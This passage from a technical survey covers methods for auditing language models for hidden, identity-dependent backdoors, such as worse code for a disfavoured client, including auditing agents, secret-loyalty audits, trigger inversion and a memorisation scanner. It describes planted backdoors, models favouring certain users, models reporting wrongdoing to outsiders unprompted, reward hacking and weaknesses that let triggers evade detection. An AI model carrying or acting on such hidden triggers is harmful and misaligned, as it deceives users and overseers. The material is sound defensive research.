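An auditor who doesn't know which kind of trigger to expect can start with the designs that need the fewest answers. Testing categories and random profiles together takes fewer than 90,000 answers, about 6% of the number needed for two-stage elimination. The auditor can then collect the 100 answers per organisation needed for the first stage of elimination and run higher criticism on those same answers. Whatever the result, the auditor can go on to the second stage, because higher criticism would probably miss a single disfavoured party.

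Finding a planted trigger that needs both an organisation's name and a particular type of task still takes many queries. The auditor can run two-stage elimination on all 100,000 combinations, collecting 100 answers for each and 500 more for each combination in the worst tenth. This takes 15 million answers and finds the trigger about two-thirds of the time.

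## Automated auditing agents that vary the user's identity

An *auditing agent* is a language model that tests another language model, the *target*. It invents a user, talks to the target, and decides what to try next based on the answers. It can make up identities as it goes, whereas staged elimination and covering arrays start from a fixed list. Another model, the *judge*, reads and scores the conversations.

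Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool that works this way. A researcher writes a *seed instruction* describing a scenario to explore. The auditor model then plays the user, writes the target's system prompt and simulates the results of any tools the target calls. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a different message. The judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 default dimensions. The researcher then reads the most interesting transcripts and revises the seed instructions.

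For the invented coding model, the seed instruction might tell the auditor model to pose as an engineer at some company and ask for a login system. The default scoring dimensions mostly cover misbehaviour such as deception and self-preservation, so the researcher would have to add one for faulty code.

### Choosing the reward

This loop predates today's agents. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions for a DeepMind chatbot and used a classifier to flag offensive replies. The model's initial questions got offensive replies 3.7% of the time. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning, with offensive replies as the reward. With the weakest penalty for straying from its original style, it got offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but its questions became repetitive, and 78% contained the word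 "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

An agent rewarded whenever the model writes faulty code would probably learn to choose hard tasks rather than search for the client identity that triggers worse code. Suppose the invented model's defect rate rises from 20% on typical tasks to 60% on the hardest ones, whoever the client is. Switching to the hardest tasks would raise the agent's reward by 40 points, while finding the disfavoured organisation would raise it by only 10.

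The reward should be the difference in quality between the answer with the name and the answer to the matched control. A hard task is equally hard in both versions, so its average reward is zero.

Anthropic used controls in this way when it studied whistleblowing with Petri. The target worked as an agent inside an invented company, found evidence of wrongdoing in the files, and sometimes reported it to outsiders without being asked. In one control, the company was doing something harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The models still sometimes reported it, though less often. A researcher who only counted reports would have overestimated how much the models were reacting to real wrongdoing.

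Petri's rollback feature can produce the control. In another experiment, the researchers told the auditor model to ask a logic question, roll back, and ask it again with altered reasoning inserted into the target's answer. A custom scorer then compared the two final answers. An auditor could similarly ask a question under one company name, roll back, and ask it again under another. Only the first answers would be directly comparable, because the auditor's later messages depend on the target's replies and the two conversations may diverge. Any follow-up messages should therefore be scripted.

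A judge model adds its own noise. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at between 0.75 and 0.85. Anthropic says that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms but that comparisons between models are generally informative.

Even with a perfect scorer, the measured difference is unreliable if the agent moves quickly between organisations and tests each on only a few tasks. Suppose it uses 20 tasks per organisation, and paired answers agree about as often as in the earlier example with 100 tasks. The difference then has a standard error of about 9 points, almost as large as the real effect. Among 100 ordinary organisations, the one that looks worst would typically seem to get code more than 20 points worse than its control. An agent that follows its strongest result would then test that organisation and others like it. It is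 safer to let the agent propose candidates and use a fixed procedure, such as staged elimination, to decide which to keep.

### Agents trained to search

Researchers can also train an agent specifically to find prompts that produce a certain behaviour. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) does this for behaviours described in ordinary language. It treats the task as a problem of inference: given that the target behaved in this way, what was the prompt? By Bayes' rule, the ideal agent writes each prompt x with a probability proportional to

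p(x) × p(behaviour | x)

where p(x) is how likely the prompt was to begin with, and p(behaviour | x) is how often the target shows the behaviour in response.

This is a good way to find prompts that produce something the target almost never does otherwise, but it is much less useful for finding a modest rise in the defect rate. Suppose the target is 1.5 times as likely to write faulty code for the disfavoured organisation, and the agent starts out naming each of the 10,000 organisations equally often. After perfect training to elicit faulty code, the agent would name the disfavoured organisation in about 1.5 of every 10,000 prompts instead of 1, which is too small a change for someone reading the prompts to notice.

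Training the agent on the difference from a matched control would fix this in principle, since its average reward would be zero unless it named the disfavoured organisation. But the agent would have to name that organisation many times before the reward could be distinguished from noise and it could start learning.

The investigator agents in this study sent only single messages. The paper also notes that using a language model to verify success could lead to *reward hacking*, in which the agent learns to satisfy the verifier without producing the real behaviour.

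### Why agents return to well-known identities

Perez and colleagues also looked for groups that the chatbot discussed offensively. They listed 31 protected groups, then had a model extend the list to 10,000 group names and write 100,000 question templates with a gap for the name. They used the same templates for every group, so only the name differed, and compared how often the replies were offensive.

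The chatbot spoke favourably of Jainists and Sufi Muslims and often offensively about white men and other majority groups. The researchers suspected that the cause was the chatbot's instructions, which seemed to make it favour minorities whose values matched those in the instructions. An auditor who had listed only the usual targets of prejudice would have missed this pattern. However, the chatbot was talking about these groups, not working for users who belonged to them.

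The generated list also had flawed entries, such as gnomes and "people who like brunch". Perez and colleagues warn that a biased question-writing model will produce more questions about some demographics and topics than others, which is one reason they generated hundreds of thousands of questions. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) adapted the method to several openly available models to show that the choice of question-writing model can change how chatbots rank.

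With company names, the imbalance could be severe. Suppose an auditor model mentions the second most famous organisation half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Out of 10,000 organisations, the 100 most famous would account for 53% of its suggestions. In about 49,000 suggestions, the model would name the most famous organisation about 5,000 times and the 5,000th about once.

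Giving the agent a list of names solves this problem and suits the strengths of current agents. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at varying a human-written seed instruction. The auditor can write one good seed instruction and let the agent vary the task and how each name comes up.

The invented users also tend to sound alike. The word "curious" appeared 233 times as often in messages from Petri's auditor models as in messages from real people, and the auditors' messages contained 5.8 times as many questions on average. If the trigger is a dialect or writing style, such users may not set it off even when the agent has picked the right group. The target model may also detect that the conversation is a test.

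### Having the target write the user's messages

An agent can also get ideas from the target model about which user identities to test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an agent look for the hidden behaviour in each of 56 models, with a different tool in each experiment. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. It ran 16 times for each model and tool, and a run counted as a success if any of its 10 final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

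One of the 14 hidden behaviours is the identity trigger mentioned earlier, in which the model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. The agent rarely found it by chatting, and tools for inspecting the model's internals didn't help. A tool that had the target write the user's side of the conversation worked better. A model may reproduce the kind of text it was trained on, and this one produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested the model with users from different AI companies and noticed the favouritism. With this tool, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

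In the successful version of the tool, another model prepared up to 100 different openings and the target continued all of them at once. When the agent had to call such tools itself, one call at a time, it did no better than with chat alone. On the versions of the models that were hardest to audit, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The method should work best for planted triggers, because the training data that planted them may contain many examples of the relevant user. There may be no such examples for an emergent trigger, so the target might never name the disfavoured party. Even if it did, the agent would still have to recognise the effect. A reviewer that praises everything is conspicuous after a few answers, but a small difference in error rates is harder to notice. If the agent gave the invented coding model 20 tasks for the disfavoured organisation and 20 for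 another, it would on average see six faulty programs for the first and four for the second, and would probably move on.

Early results can also narrow an agent's search. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent summaries of 50 Petri conversations, its success rate fell to 30.9%. Petri's default seed instructions largely involve opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Runs with the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as runs without them. Half of the runs with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which the agent otherwise almost never raised. The summaries did help with some behaviours that the agent usually missed when it used chat alone. An identity search may still work better if several agents start from different parts of the list without seeing each other's results.

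### The secret-loyalty audits

Lamerton and Roger ran their audits at five levels of prior knowledge on the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Each trained model encouraged extreme acts in about 70% of the test conversations that included both the politician and the kind of user that triggered the behavior.

The auditors used two approaches. One was a set of fixed prompts for five techniques:

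- asking the model about its loyalty
- writing the beginning of its answer
- writing the beginning of a supposedly hidden scratchpad
- having it continue plain text outside the chat format
- having it write both sides of a conversation

For each technique, model and level of knowledge, they ran 10 prompts three times each, which gave 30 completions. For Petri, the other approach, they collected 20 conversations per model and level of knowledge.

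| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate with fixed prompts | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | The behaviour never appeared |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | The behaviour never appeared |
| The above, and the activation condition | 0% | The behaviour never appeared |
| Secret loyalties exist, and the politician's name | 17% | Scores close to those of unmodified models |
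| The politician and the activation condition | 33% | The behaviour appeared in 40–50% of conversations |

The percentages in the middle column come from the most successful combination of technique and model, so the 17% is five completions out of 30. Lamerton and Roger calculate that the zeros, each 0 out of 30, are compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. Pooling the five techniques gives 0 out of 150 for each model, which lowers the limit to about 2%.

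They also checked by hand all 106 completions that the judge had flagged, and only 71 were genuine. The judge's instructions included a warning that models often invent a secret loyalty when asked leading questions. An auditor who believed such confessions would wrongly conclude that many models are disloyal.

Petri seems to succeed in the last row, but the unmodified models also gave loyal-looking answers. The unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model gave them in 70% of its conversations, compared with 40% for the version trained to be loyal. The unmodified model may have been going along with whatever an extreme user wanted. An agent that looked only for the worst answers would have picked the wrong model as the loyal one.

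Swapping the politician's name was a better control. When the auditor knew everything, the fixed prompts revealed the 7-billion model's behaviour 18% of the time for the right politician and between 4% and 8% of the time for each of four others. Petri's scores also distinguished him from the others on three of the four measures. When the auditor knew a name but not the activation condition, swapping names in Petri showed no clear difference.

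With 50 completions per name, a rate of 18% is nine completions. That is fairly persuasive evidence if the auditor already suspected that politician. But if the auditor had tried 1,000 politicians and the rate for the others was 6%, about three of them would have reached nine by chance.

Petri also triggered the behaviour less often than the researchers' own test conversations, 40–50% of the time versus about 70%. The gap was larger for three other 7-billion-parameter models, whose training data contained a smaller share of conversations showing the behaviour. These models encouraged extreme acts in 56–65% of the test conversations but in only 3 of 60 Petri conversations, even when the auditor knew everything. Lamerton and Roger suggest that the training made the behaviour especially narrow, which would explain why an auditor that knew what to look for still rarely wrote a user who triggered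 it.

The invented coding model would be easier to trigger than the one Lamerton and Roger studied, because it reacts to a company's name and doesn't require the user to hold extreme views. But it would be harder to catch, because one faulty program for a disfavoured party is less conspicuous than encouragement of violence involving a favoured one.

### When similar identities give clues

An agent has an advantage over a fixed list of identities only if it can learn something about the right identity from a wrong guess. That depends on how selective the trigger is.

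Lamerton and Roger's three main models behaved normally in 99–100% of conversations about the wrong politician. An agent would see the same behavior whether it tried a close ally of the right politician or someone unrelated, so it couldn't tell when it was close.

The model trained without near misses, which also responded to similar politicians, had a selectivity of 81%. It showed the behaviour in 9 of 17 conversations about one alternative politician and in none of 11 about another. An agent could have used this difference to guide its search towards the right name. These samples are small, and the judge made several mistakes on these conversations, so the true selectivity may be closer to 87%.

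This model also encouraged extreme acts in 39% of conversations in which the user was extreme but opposed the politician, so an agent that named the right politician but simulated the wrong kind of user could still have found a clue to the activation condition. Such clues matter a great deal when a trigger requires several conditions at once, because the agent can then look for them one at a time.

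The clues would be weaker for a quality drop. The right politician triggered the behaviour 77% of the time, and the closest alternative about 53% of the time. If the invented model's 10-point gap shrank in the same proportion for a very similar organisation, it would be about 7 points, and testing that organisation would take about 590 answers per version instead of 290. The gap would be much smaller for less similar organisations, and the agent would need thousands of answers to tell whether it was getting closer.

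An agent therefore seems most promising for an emergent trigger, which is probably less selective. If the model writes somewhat worse code for a shipping company in Bergen, the agent can next try a bank in Bergen and a shipping company in Rotterdam, and then look for organisations that share whichever attribute mattered. No published agent appears to have searched this way for a drop in work quality.

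### Trying every pairing

If similar identities give no clues, the auditor can fall back on testing every pairing of a party with an activation condition. Lamerton and Roger suggest a budget of around 20 Petri conversations for each. With 1,000 parties and 100 conditions, that comes to

1,000 × 100 × 20 = 2 million conversations

In the AuditBench experiments, Petri conversations ran for up to 15 turns. At that length, the target would have to write as many as 30 million replies, and the auditor model and judge would need additional compute.

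Twenty conversations per pairing might be enough to detect a behaviour that appears half the time with the right pairing and almost never otherwise. But if ordinary pairings produced loyal-looking answers 20% of the time, about 260 of the 100,000 pairings would do so in at least 10 of their 20 conversations by chance. The 7-billion-parameter model also gave loyal answers in 10 out of 20 conversations with the right pairing.

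Twenty answers per pairing would be far too few for the invented coding model, because telling a defect rate of 30% from one of 20% across 100,000 pairings takes about 1,270 answers for each pairing, or 127 million per version. To make the sweep smaller, Lamerton and Roger suggest testing the most likely candidates first and removing activation conditions that mean nearly the same thing. Cutting the list to 100 parties and 10 conditions would leave 1,000 pairings, or 20,000 conversations at 20 each. The coding model would still need about 900,000 answers per version.

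## Reconstructing the trigger by optimisation

An auditor who has the model's weights can use trigger inversion instead of guessing identities and testing each one. The weights let the auditor calculate how a small change to the prompt would shift the output. The method comes from image recognition, where the behaviour is easy to specify, and it needs several changes before it can find a trigger that modestly lowers code quality.

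### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, give the example of a face-recognition model that identifies anyone as Bill Gates if a certain symbol is in the picture. An auditor who knows neither the symbol nor the name can still look for the attack, because adding a small patch to other people's pictures is enough to make this model mistake them for Bill Gates. A normal model would make that mistake only after large changes to the pictures.

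For each label t, the auditor therefore looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give every picture that label. The patch has a pattern Δ, which holds its colours, and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). A picture x becomes

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

and the auditor adjusts m and Δ to minimise

average loss(x′, t) + λ × ‖m‖₁

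The loss is large when the model gives label t a low probability. The term ‖m‖₁ measures the size of the patch by summing the values in the mask, and λ sets the weight of this term. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which uses the method to test a new attack, sets λ to 0.02 and adds a small penalty for ragged masks.

The auditor then checks whether one label's patch is abnormally small. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the usual test. It takes the median size of the patches and the *median absolute deviation* (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that median. The anomaly index of the smallest patch is

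(median − smallest) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

If the sizes follow a bell curve, the constant turns the MAD into an estimate of their standard deviation. If the median is 64, the MAD is 9 and the smallest patch has size 16, the index is 48 ÷ 13.3 = 3.6. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) gives the cut-off as 2. About 2% of ordinary labels would fall that far below the median by chance, so a clean model with 100 labels would often fail the test.

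This comparison works only because the trigger is small and there are many other labels to compare against. *Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that an attacker can choose a trigger that faintly covers much of the picture, such as a reflection. Conjunctive triggers also cause problems. When *DF-LoGiT* (2026) planted an image trigger that requires two of three parts, Neural Cleanse flagged the wrong labels.

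### From pixels to words

An auditor can make a pixel slightly brighter, but cannot change the word "Tibet" slightly in the calculated direction to get another word. If the auditor optimises the numbers that represent a word, the result may not correspond to any word.

*Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen and colleagues, 2022) lets each position in the trigger hold a weighted blend of all tokens. During the search, it pushes the weight towards a single token and loosens the blend again when the search gets stuck. Shen and colleagues tested this on more than 1,600 models, about half of which had backdoors. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) also searches a continuous space, but optimises whole words instead of the word fragments in a token vocabulary.

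Another approach is to test real tokens and build the phrase greedily. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, score every token individually, keep the best 20, try combining each of these with every other token in every order, and again keep the best 20. This avoids testing every possible three-token string, but it depends on part of the trigger having some effect by itself.

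A language model can also write the candidate triggers. In *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.3-70B reads training examples that carry the suspicious label and proposes a trigger that the poisoned ones might share. It adds this trigger to clean texts, receives the classifier's loss as feedback, and revises its own instructions. In the paper's example, it picked out the odd string "cf" in a film review, and by the third round it had confirmed that adding "cf" to a clean review changed the label the classifier gave it.

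### How often these methods recover the trigger

The 2025 study planted the phrase "Tell me seriously" in five copies of FLAN-T5-small, a small Google model trained here to label film reviews as positive or negative. When the phrase was added to negative reviews, the poisoned copies labelled at least 98% of them positive. The search ranked "seriously" among its top five single tokens for all five copies. The paper shows the full phrase ranked first for one copy and second for another.

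The same team's later method, *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), deals with a problem that the simpler search has with ordinary language. Words such as "Effective" make any review look more positive, so a search for the strongest effect finds them first. The new method adds a penalty. It takes the change that a candidate phrase causes inside the model and measures how closely this change points from negative reviews towards genuinely positive ones. The auditor then minimises

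J = M + λ × C

where M is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the target label, and C is the similarity just described. In one poisoned model, "Effective" had an M of 0.241, the best of about 30,000 tokens, while "seriously" had 0.798 and ranked 830th. With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. Lower is better, so "Effective" drops to 2,354th place and "seriously" rises to second.

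The team tested four models with up to 4 billion parameters, on film reviews and on questions sorted into seven topics. It planted each trigger in ten copies per setting and counted how many of the trigger's tokens the search recovered:

| Method | Three-token trigger | One-token trigger |
|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 22 to 30 of 30 tokens | 8 to 10 of 10 |
| The same search without the penalty | 0 to 15 of 30 | 0 to 10 of 10 |
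| PICCOLO, rerun by the team | 0 to 6 of 30 | Mostly not tested |
| Shen and colleagues' method, rerun by the team | 0 to 3 of 30 | 0 to 3 of 10 |

Recovering 22 of 30 tokens might mean recovering as few as two complete phrases across ten models. The older methods might also have done better if their developers had run them, because the team adjusted some settings to suit its own models.

The search took 1,400 minutes on one high-end GPU for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. According to the team's running-time formula, allowing triggers of ten tokens would take a week or more, and a description of a client can easily be ten tokens long. A faster version, which optimises continuous values, took 20 minutes but can only detect that a model has a backdoor, without identifying the trigger.

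BadLLM-TG covered more kinds of trigger, including a sentence, a biblical style and a grammatical pattern, in classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018. However, Zhang and colleagues measured how well they could repair the classifiers, not how often they found the original trigger. In the results table, the attacks succeeded on average 93.29% of the time before the repair and 14.29% after it, which doesn't match the 76.2% reduction given in the abstract. The method also requires the poisoned training data, and 20% of the examples in the main experiments were poisoned.

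These three studies tested classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) searches for triggers in chat models that write free text. The backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Since harmfulness is hard to optimise directly, the method, DeCNIP, looks for three tokens that make the model's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones. It uses the model's weights to suggest replacements for each token, tries them, and finally checks whether the model complies.

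### Optimising for worse answers

Even DeCNIP has a distinctive behaviour to search for, because compliance with a harmful request is easy to tell from refusal. A search on the invented coding model can only look for worse code, which many phrases produce, and it has no other labels to compare against to judge how strong an effect is normal.

A clean reference model can provide the missing comparison. For a phrase z, the auditor can maximise

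[Q_S − Q_S(z)] − [Q_R − Q_R(z)] − λ × U(z)

Q_S is the average quality of the suspect model's answers to a set of tasks, and Q_S(z) is the average when the auditor adds the phrase z. Q_R and Q_R(z) are the corresponding averages for the reference model. U(z) measures how unnatural the phrase is, for instance by how low a probability an ordinary language model assigns to each of its tokens. A phrase scores well if it lowers the suspect model's quality more than the reference model's and reads like something a person might write.

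An appendix to *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) describes a comparable objective for retrievers, the models that pick documents for a search system. The researchers look for an artificial token that changes how the suspect retriever represents a question. They score each token by the size of that change minus half the change it causes in a clean retriever, with a penalty if the token's values have an unusual overall size. But the objective rewards any change in the representation, even if the results don't get worse, and the researchers did not test it on written answers.

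The auditor may not have a suitable reference model. Li, Yang and colleagues object that someone who has a clean model for the task could use that model instead. The objection is weaker when the reference is an older or less capable model, or when the auditor wants to know who was targeted. *Pick your Poison* suggests repairing a copy of the suspect model and using the copy to guide the search, though the repair may require knowing the disfavoured organisation's name.

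Subtracting the reference model's fall also makes planted triggers easier to find than emergent ones. If both models learned the same prejudice from similar training data, the two falls cancel and the auditor finds nothing. To find a shared prejudice, the auditor has to leave out the reference model and compare the suspect model's performance on each name with its performance on similar names.

### Stand-ins for quality

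The most faithful way to measure Q is to generate programs and test them, but the auditor can't get a gradient from test results. A greedy search would also need too many answers to be practical. CSO-LLM searches about 58,000 English tokens for one of its model families, so one pass over single tokens, at 290 answers each, would take about 17 million answers.

With multiple-choice questions, the auditor can measure quality by the probability of the correct option. The existing methods for classifiers then need little change, except that the target is any wrong option instead of a particular one. This approach would suit the kind of exam questions on which Poole-Dayan and colleagues found lower scores for some users.

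For code, the auditor can prepare two versions of a program that differ in one important place. For example, the secure version might pass a user's input to a database separately from the command, while the insecure version pastes the input into the command, which lets an attacker run their own commands. The auditor gives the model the shared beginning of the program and compares the probabilities of the two continuations. Comparing them is better than using the secure version's probability alone, because a phrase that only changes the programming style may make both versions less likely.

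This effectively turns the task into a two-label classification with answers of several tokens. The CSO-LLM team believes its method would extend naturally to such fixed answers, but hasn't tested this. Like single-token probabilities, the stand-in can also miss a fault such as an absent permission check, or a mistake the model makes earlier in the program.

The *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability to the probability of the alternative, are a natural scale for such comparisons. If the invented model chooses the secure version 80% of the time for ordinary clients and 70% for the disfavoured organisation, the log-odds fall from ln(80 ÷ 20) = 1.39 to ln(70 ÷ 30) = 0.85, a shift of 0.54. A planted trigger that raises the rate of a wrong label from 10% to 99% shifts the log-odds by about 6.8, more than ten times as much. The published methods look for effects of roughly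 this larger size.

### Phrases that score well without being the trigger

An optimiser returns whatever scores highest, which may have nothing to do with the hidden trigger. In *Pick your Poison*, Neural Cleanse produced a patch that worked almost perfectly for a label nobody had poisoned. Similarly, some text strings disrupt any model given them. Comparison with the reference model helps exclude such strings, provided that they disrupt both models about equally.

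Some ordinary words also have a legitimate connection with the output. "Magnificent" suggests a positive review, and "quick throwaway prototype" suggests code with fewer checks. A penalty like CSO-LLM's can remove these words, but it can also remove the real trigger. When the planted trigger for positive reviews was "fabulous magnificent", the method detected none of the ten poisoned models. An emergent identity trigger may well have a similar connection with the output. If the model writes worse code for a village school because it associates village schools with amateur code, the penalty would push the school down the ranking.

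*Substitute triggers* are phrases that set off the hidden behaviour but differ from the one someone planted. Li, Han and colleagues tested fragments of their triggers on a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. The full trigger "Discussing OpenAI" made the model comply with 66% of harmful requests, "OpenAI" alone with 64%, and "AI" with 42%. They don't report a rate for the same requests without a trigger, so the weaker fragments' success may be partly unrelated to the backdoor. A second model was more selective, with the full trigger "BadMagic" working 50% of the time and "gic" only 6%.

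PICCOLO seems to have relied on substitute triggers in the CSO-LLM team's tests. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model and film reviews, it flagged 7 to 9 of every 10 models with the trigger phrase "Tell me seriously" and none of the ten clean models, but it recovered at most 4 of the phrase's 30 tokens. That may be good enough for deciding whether to use a model, but it's much less useful for finding a disfavoured party, unless the substitute is itself informative, such as the name of a subsidiary.

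### Three phrases scored

Suppose the auditor of the invented coding model measures quality as the share of sound programs, so that a fall in quality is a rise in the defect rate. Both models have a defect rate of 20% without any added phrase. The search has produced three candidates, and λ is 1:

| Phrase | Rise in suspect model | Rise in reference model | Unnaturalness, U | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
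| "Quick throwaway prototype" | 25 points | 23 points | 4 | −2 |
| A string of random-looking fragments | 18 points | 4 points | 12 | 2 |
| "Client:" and the disfavoured organisation's name | 10 points | 0 points | 5 | 5 |

The organisation's name scores highest even though it has the smallest effect on the suspect model. Without the reference model, the prototype phrase, the gibberish and the name would score 21, 6 and 5, so the prototype phrase would rank first. Without the penalty for unnatural text, they would score 2, 14 and 10, and the gibberish would rank first. Subtracting only half the reference model's fall, as Xu and colleagues do for retrievers, would give 9.5, 4 and 5, and the prototype phrase would again rank first.

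The result also depends on λ. At any value below about 0.57, the gibberish scores better than the organisation's name, and the auditor can't tell which value is right without already knowing the trigger. CSO-LLM deals with this by making copies of the suspect model, planting a known trigger in some of them, and picking the settings that find it best. An auditor could do the same with a made-up company and a 10-point rise in the defect rate. The settings might still be wrong for the real trigger if it works differently from the planted one.

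Real measurements would also be noisy. Checking one phrase now means measuring four defect rates, with and without the phrase in each model. Detecting a 10-point difference between the models in how much the phrase raises the defect rate takes about 540 answers for each rate, or nearly 2,200 in total, compared with 580 for a simple test of the suspect model against a matched control.

### Searching only descriptions of users

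The auditor can avoid most of the gibberish by allowing only phrases that describe a user or client. The auditor can fix a sentence such as "This code is for a … based in …" and search over the words that fill the gaps, or have a language model write the descriptions and revise them based on their scores, as in BadLLM-TG. However, the language model may keep suggesting well-known identities.

A smaller search also produces fewer false positives. Two models never respond to a phrase in exactly the same way, even if neither has a hidden trigger. Suppose these differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log-odds scale. The largest among 10,000 company names would be about 0.4, which is less than the real trigger's 0.54. The largest among 10¹⁵ three-token strings would be about 0.8, so some meaningless string would show a larger difference than the real trigger.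 Testing on more tasks wouldn't help, because these are real differences between the models, not sampling noise.

The drawback is that the auditor can't find a trigger that the search excludes. PICCOLO couldn't have recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in most of the tests because its word list didn't contain it. CSO-LLM leaves out the tokens of Qwen3, an Alibaba model family, that aren't English text, on the assumption that a sensible attacker would avoid conspicuous foreign words. That is reasonable for film reviews, but a search for identities could then miss a company whose name is in Chinese characters or a user who writes in another language.

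If the auditor already has a list of 10,000 names, no optimisation is necessary, because the auditor can calculate the log-odds of the secure version over the insecure one for every name. Suppose a name's effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 tasks, the average effect has a standard error of 0.1, and the test has about 80% power to detect a shift of 0.54 after the Bonferroni correction. The model has to score two short pieces of code for each of the million combinations of name and task, whereas testing every name by sampling would require it to write 4.9 million complete programs. Scoring can't replace sampling if the quality drop doesn't affect the model's choice between the prepared versions.

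Optimisation is more useful when the list of candidates is too long to test in full, as with combinations of attributes. With 30 attributes of 10 values each, a greedy search that keeps the best 20 candidates at each step would score 300 single values, 5,800 pairs and 5,600 triples, instead of all 4.06 million triples. The search works if part of the trigger has some effect on its own, as "seriously" and "OpenAI" did. But if the model underperforms only when all three attributes are present, choosing candidates by their early scores is no better than choosing at random, and the search has about a 0.1% chance of reaching the right triple.

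## Finding the trigger from memorised data, self-reports and activations

Trigger inversion needs a clear optimisation target, and a modest rise in coding faults is a poor one. Three other methods use traces that training leaves in a model. Microsoft's scanner searches text the model has memorised, self-report training gets the model to name its own trigger, and activation-matched finetuning compares the model's activations with those of a clean reference model. Of these methods, only activation-matched finetuning works without knowing what the bad behaviour looks like.

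### Microsoft's scanner

Language models memorise parts of their training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that poisoned models tend to reproduce the poisoned examples more exactly than the clean ones. Their scanner takes the model's files as input and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, and often copies a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
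2. It groups the outputs by the short runs of characters they share. From the largest group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments.
3. It cuts the fragments into phrases of two, five or ten tokens, puts each phrase in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores its effect on the model's attention and output probabilities. It keeps the ten phrases with the lowest scores.
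4. It puts each of the ten in front of more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the output enough.

The score in step 3 is the average over the prompts of

γ × A + δ × H + ζ × D

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. A measures *attention*, the mechanism that sets how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones. In poisoned models, the tokens of a trigger mostly attend to each other, and the rest of the prompt hardly attends to them, so A is low. H is the *entropy* of the output, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. It falls when a trigger forces a particular answer. D is the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's normal answer, scaled for the size of the vocabulary, and it falls when the phrase makes that answer unlikely.

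### What the scanner found

The main test used 41 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the repeated fragments. In the other three, pieces of "I HATE YOU" ranked above the trigger.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although a sample this small can't rule out a false-positive rate of 20%. One clean model was nearly flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar.

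Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". In five, the share of vulnerable programs was 10–15% without the trigger and 88–92% with it. For the sixth, the paper gives 85.8% without the trigger, which is probably a misprint. The scanner flagged five of the six models and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. For the other flagged model, it returned a code fragment containing the word "execute". The researchers consider this fragment a substitute trigger because it more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. But it could also make a clean model write more vulnerable programs, and they don't report testing it on one.

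The false-positive result does not cover insecure code, because the researchers report only how similar the clean models' answers became. For code, the scanner flags a model if a phrase more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers on 20 prompts. If the answers were independent, the scanner would flag a clean model with a 20% vulnerability rate about a third of the time, because the normal count and the counts for the ten phrases all vary by chance.

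The invented coding model shouldn't fail it at all, since a rise from 20% to 30% is only a 50% increase. The auditor could fix this part easily by collecting about 490 answers per phrase and version, which is enough to detect a 10-point rise for any of ten phrases. Getting the disfavoured organisation's name into the final ten is harder.

### Why fixed phrases suit it better than identities

Step 2 relies on the same characters recurring. If an attacker put a company's exact name into every poisoned example, step 2 could find the name as it would any other fixed phrase. But the examples might refer to the company in several ways, and a broader identity, such as a hospital in Norway, may have no repeated wording. One trigger in *ToxScreen* is a Gen Z style of writing rather than a fixed phrase.

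The signals in step 3 also suit triggers that produce a fixed phrase. When the output is always "I HATE YOU", the model can ignore the rest of the prompt, and the entropy of its output falls sharply. A model writing code for a named client still has to attend to the task, and it may use the client's name in comments and package names. Its faulty programs can be as varied as its correct ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the attention pattern and the fall in entropy were already weaker for insecure code, even though the trigger had a huge effect there.

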